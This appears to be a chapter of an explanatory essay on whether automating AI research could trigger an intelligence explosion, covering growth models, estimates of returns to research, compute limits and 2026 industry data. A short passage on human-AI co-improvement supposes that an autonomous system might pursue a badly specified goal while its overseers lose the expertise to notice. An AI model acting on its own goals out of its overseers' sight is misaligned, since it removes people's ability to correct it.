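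He sees three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, so that eventually no better machine is possible. Returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. Together these gains would amount to only about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. Or a more intelligent system may be no better at designing other systems.

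Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of these structural obstacles. He replies that small differences in people's design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, whose work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might therefore lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next. The example is weak, though, because the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small, and designing a computer is a different task from designing something more intelligent than oneself.

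A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers found worth thinking about. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains set a limit that no teaching can remove. A designer of AI can change the equivalent of the brain, so the limit may be much higher. But Good's argument has the same form as the parody, so it needs evidence about how better researchers affect AI research.

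The thesis could also be true of one ability and false of others. Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version uses one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as science. An explosion in programming ability matters to science only if scientific ability rises with it, or if systems that excel at programming can build systems that excel at science. The uneven abilities of today's models give some reason to doubt that all abilities would rise together.

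### Can an isolated mind amplify itself?

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen rejected the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. He argued that intelligence depends on constant exchange with the world through a body, tools and other people. A program that rewrote itself inside a closed computer would lack this exchange, which intelligence needs to grow. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people and machines instead. He also suggested that an artificial mind might lack values, because values need a rich environment, and that this lack would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off.

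Chalmers answered that builders can supply whatever is missing, either by giving the system a robotic body and putting it among other intelligent systems, or by simulating an environment along with the mind. The worry about values then no longer applies, since it concerned only a system without a rich environment.

This answers the objection in principle, but each round of the loop must then wait for the environment to respond. In AI research, that environment is mostly a cluster of computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps. In biology, feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Heylighen's objection is therefore weak against a loop confined to AI research, but stronger against the idea that such a loop would soon lead to mastery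 of every other subject.

### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it advances, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it says:

growth rate of A = k · L^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is the quality of the software, usually its efficiency, or how much useful work it does per unit of computation. *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent unless research effort increases.

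While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers those computers can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. If efficiency tripled every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, an automated workforce would grow that much in just over four years.

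If *A* replaces *L*, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses a first doubling of 12 months and a *λ* of 0.6.

| β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 6 months | about 90 months |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.75 | about 31 months | about 200 months |

In all three cases the software ends up 1,024 times as good as it was, but a modest difference in how fast ideas run out changes the time this takes from seven and a half years to almost seventeen.

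With *β* at 0.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation fits infinitely many of them into just under 15 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth. The date only marks the time by which something outside the equation must limit growth, as when a growing population runs out of food.

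Ord also points out that, because *A* stands for efficiency, a model of this kind describes growth in the number of equally able workers rather than in their intelligence. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the workers could also look for ways to make their successors more intelligent. However, he warns that even unlimited efficiency might not make a system better than people at work that can't be checked automatically.

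### Estimates from past research

After full automation, progress speeds up if the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate this ratio, which they call *r*. It is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. The fast case in the table has an *r* of 1.2 and the slow one 0.8.

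Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected Epoch AI's estimates for five fields. The last column below applies the growth model to each, assuming for simplicity that researchers never duplicate work.

| Field | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
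| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort there by counting the people who published papers, which doesn't measure how good the researchers were. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for two things that such figures miss: better ways of using a model after its main training, and entirely new capabilities. They think each might double *r*, and their best guess is a value between about 1 and 4.

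The pace of progress varies greatly across that range. If the first doubling after automation took a month and *r* were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* were 0.7, progress would slow, with each doubling taking 35 per cent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

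The value of *r* alone doesn't determine this date. The fast case in the earlier table also has an *r* of 1.2, but it would take more than 13 years to reach a tenfold pace. If its first doubling took one month instead of twelve, it would take 13 months. A forecast of an explosion therefore depends as much on the speed of research when automation is complete as on whether returns diminish.

The historical estimates of efficiency gains may also be too high for AI systems that design their successors on a fixed set of computers. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the past gain depended on bigger computers, which these systems would not have.

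*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that computing hardware stays fixed. Its model links several research sectors, so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result as long as automation advances quickly enough.

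Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop 65 per cent and the chip production loop 80 per cent. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 96 per cent. But one mistake about diminishing returns could make all three estimates too high. The papers don't provide independent support either, because Tom Davidson co-wrote both and the Forethought piece draws on mathematical work by two of his co-authors.

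### Whether research runs out of computers

AI systems that do research have to run experiments, and a fixed set of computers limits how many they can run. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 per cent as much computation as the company's largest training run, which occupies all its computers for 100 days. The company can then run at most one useful experiment a day, even if it has a million AI researchers. Better algorithms don't raise that limit, because the company uses them to train a better model in a run of the same size, and a useful experiment still needs at least 1 per cent of that run's computation.

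If experiments on models of a fixed quality remain informative, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the company run ten experiments a day instead of one, and the loop can continue.

Chan and colleagues report that nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's analysis of limited data suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and with more work they may learn to predict others. Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic because better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past. But small experiments may miss innovations that help mainly at large scale.

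Chan and colleagues note that even with enough computers, the largest training runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time, and proves that growth can reach a singularity only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it stops shrinking, no finite improvement per generation can produce a singularity.

If each new generation doubles the quality of the software and takes at least three months, the fast case in the earlier table would reach this limit at its 21st doubling. Software would then improve 16-fold a year instead of continuing to accelerate. The schedule with doublings of 19 and 12 days would be impossible from the start.

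Developers might get around the limit by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by shortening that training with more efficient algorithms. Ord doubts that the quickest cycles of self-improvement would achieve much on their own. An agent could rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up for a while, settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off.

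### Progress measured in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

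Researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents, so these tasks are not a sample of all their work. They may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would inflate the success rate. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Completing 46 per cent of the tasks is also far from doubling the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, even if AI instantly did 46 per cent of all research work and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most 1.9 times as fast.

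Anthropic's figures show a similar gap, which suggests that writing code is only part of research and development. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, but the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision was 26 per cent in August, up from 1 per cent in March.

Another part is deciding which experiments to run, an ability researchers often call taste. Jaffe and Sherburn tested it in *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or person designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the result. On each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation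 as those best attempts, and efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This result matters to the dispute about computers because, if a company can run only one experiment a day, a researcher who needs fewer than half as many experiments is worth as much as a second cluster. But the tasks were chosen in advance, so *TasteVal* doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on. It also doesn't show whether the advantage holds for experiments that take months or occupy a whole data centre, where a bad choice wastes the most time and computing power.

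The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts that November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

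Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That doesn't establish a self-reinforcing loop, because better tools could double researchers' productivity once without leading to further gains. One company's experience is also weak evidence about whether the next improvement will be easier or harder to find. OpenAI's own target is later, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's trend gives a similar date, since a time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in early 2028.

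Ord argues that time horizons could mislead anyone looking for an intelligence explosion, because they behave somewhat like the average time between failures. If a system makes one mistake in 100 steps, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000, the average distance between mistakes grows tenfold each time, while its accuracy rises only from 99 per cent to 99.9 and then 99.99. That distance could become infinite even if the system had only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

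None of these figures measures *r* for AI researchers, which would show whether the loop accelerates. Chan and colleagues say outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and the computation that runs AI researchers to estimate it. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

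### People and AI improving AI together

People remain involved in the work as long as agents fail at half of their tasks. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, both at Meta, argue that developers should deliberately keep people involved. They want companies to build AI that does research with people, and to stop treating full automation as the goal.

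Weston and Foerster expect people and AI to make faster progress together because they are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs took many smaller results and dead ends, and often combined new data with a new method. For example, the ImageNet photographs and the neural network AlexNet together changed image recognition. A good AI partner could shorten such searches. Companies made models much better at coding by building tests and training data for it. Weston and Foerster propose doing the same for research skills such as working with a human colleague to find problems, design experiments and analyse errors.

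Weston and Foerster also think it would be safer for people to take part in each step. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, whereas people who are involved throughout can see what is changing and redirect it. They still expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, but people would have guided its development and learned from the research along the way.

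The argument about speed holds only while people contribute something that AI lacks. In 2005, two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. Today's chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. If the same happens in AI research, human participation will slow it down. If people had to do 5 per cent of the work at their usual pace, research could never go more than 20 times as fast as it does without AI.

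That limit may be the better reason to keep people involved. Chan and colleagues worry that people who take less part in research will lose the chance and the expertise to notice when something goes wrong. A rule that kept people involved would preserve some of that expertise and slow the research when it would otherwise move fastest. But a company that followed the rule could fall behind one that didn't, so the rule would be hard to maintain without an agreement among competitors.

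### What the loop adds to the first general system

Good's machine was more intelligent than any person before it began to design others. Chalmers noted in 2010 that the loop could in principle start with a system well below the human level, if it could improve itself or design something better, but he knew of no clear case. The models of 2026 come close to being one, since they do a growing share of AI research even though many people would not call them general.

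If AI systems speed up research before the first general system exists, they help determine what that system is like. In the earlier example with five abilities, the weakest reaches the human level after three years, when the geometric mean of all five is about 7. Faster research brings that date forward, but it leaves the mean unchanged if every ability speeds up equally.

Automated research would probably speed up some abilities more than others, because it works best where a program can check the results. Suppose the four stronger abilities double every six months while the weakest still doubles once a year. The system becomes general on the same date, but its mean ability is about 37 instead of 7. If the company instead directs its AI researchers at the weakest ability, so that only this one doubles every six months, the system becomes general after 18 months with a mean of about 3. Automated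 research can therefore raise or lower the system's mean ability when it becomes general, depending on what the AI researchers work on and what they can fix.

How much the first general system speeds up AI research depends on whether that research needs the last ability AI lacked. If AI already does 80 per cent of the research a hundred times faster than people, and people do the rest because it requires the missing ability, research goes 4.8 times as fast as it would without AI. Once a new system acquires that ability, it can do the rest too. Research could then go a hundred times as fast as it would without AI, or roughly 20 times its previous pace, if computers and training time allow.

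If the last ability AI needed to become general were something like understanding speech or folding laundry, AI would already be doing all the research by the time it gained that ability. The system would be far above the human level in most respects, but becoming general would not in itself change the pace of progress.

The evidence from 2026 points to something between these cases. Models already choose experiments well, at least on the tasks in *TasteVal*, and they are excellent at coding and optimisation. But METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and models still retain little from one project to the next unless they keep good notes. Research requires both designing useful evaluations and retaining knowledge between projects. If these abilities are among the last to reach human level, AI will speed up progress towards the first general system only moderately,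 and much of the acceleration will come after that system is built.
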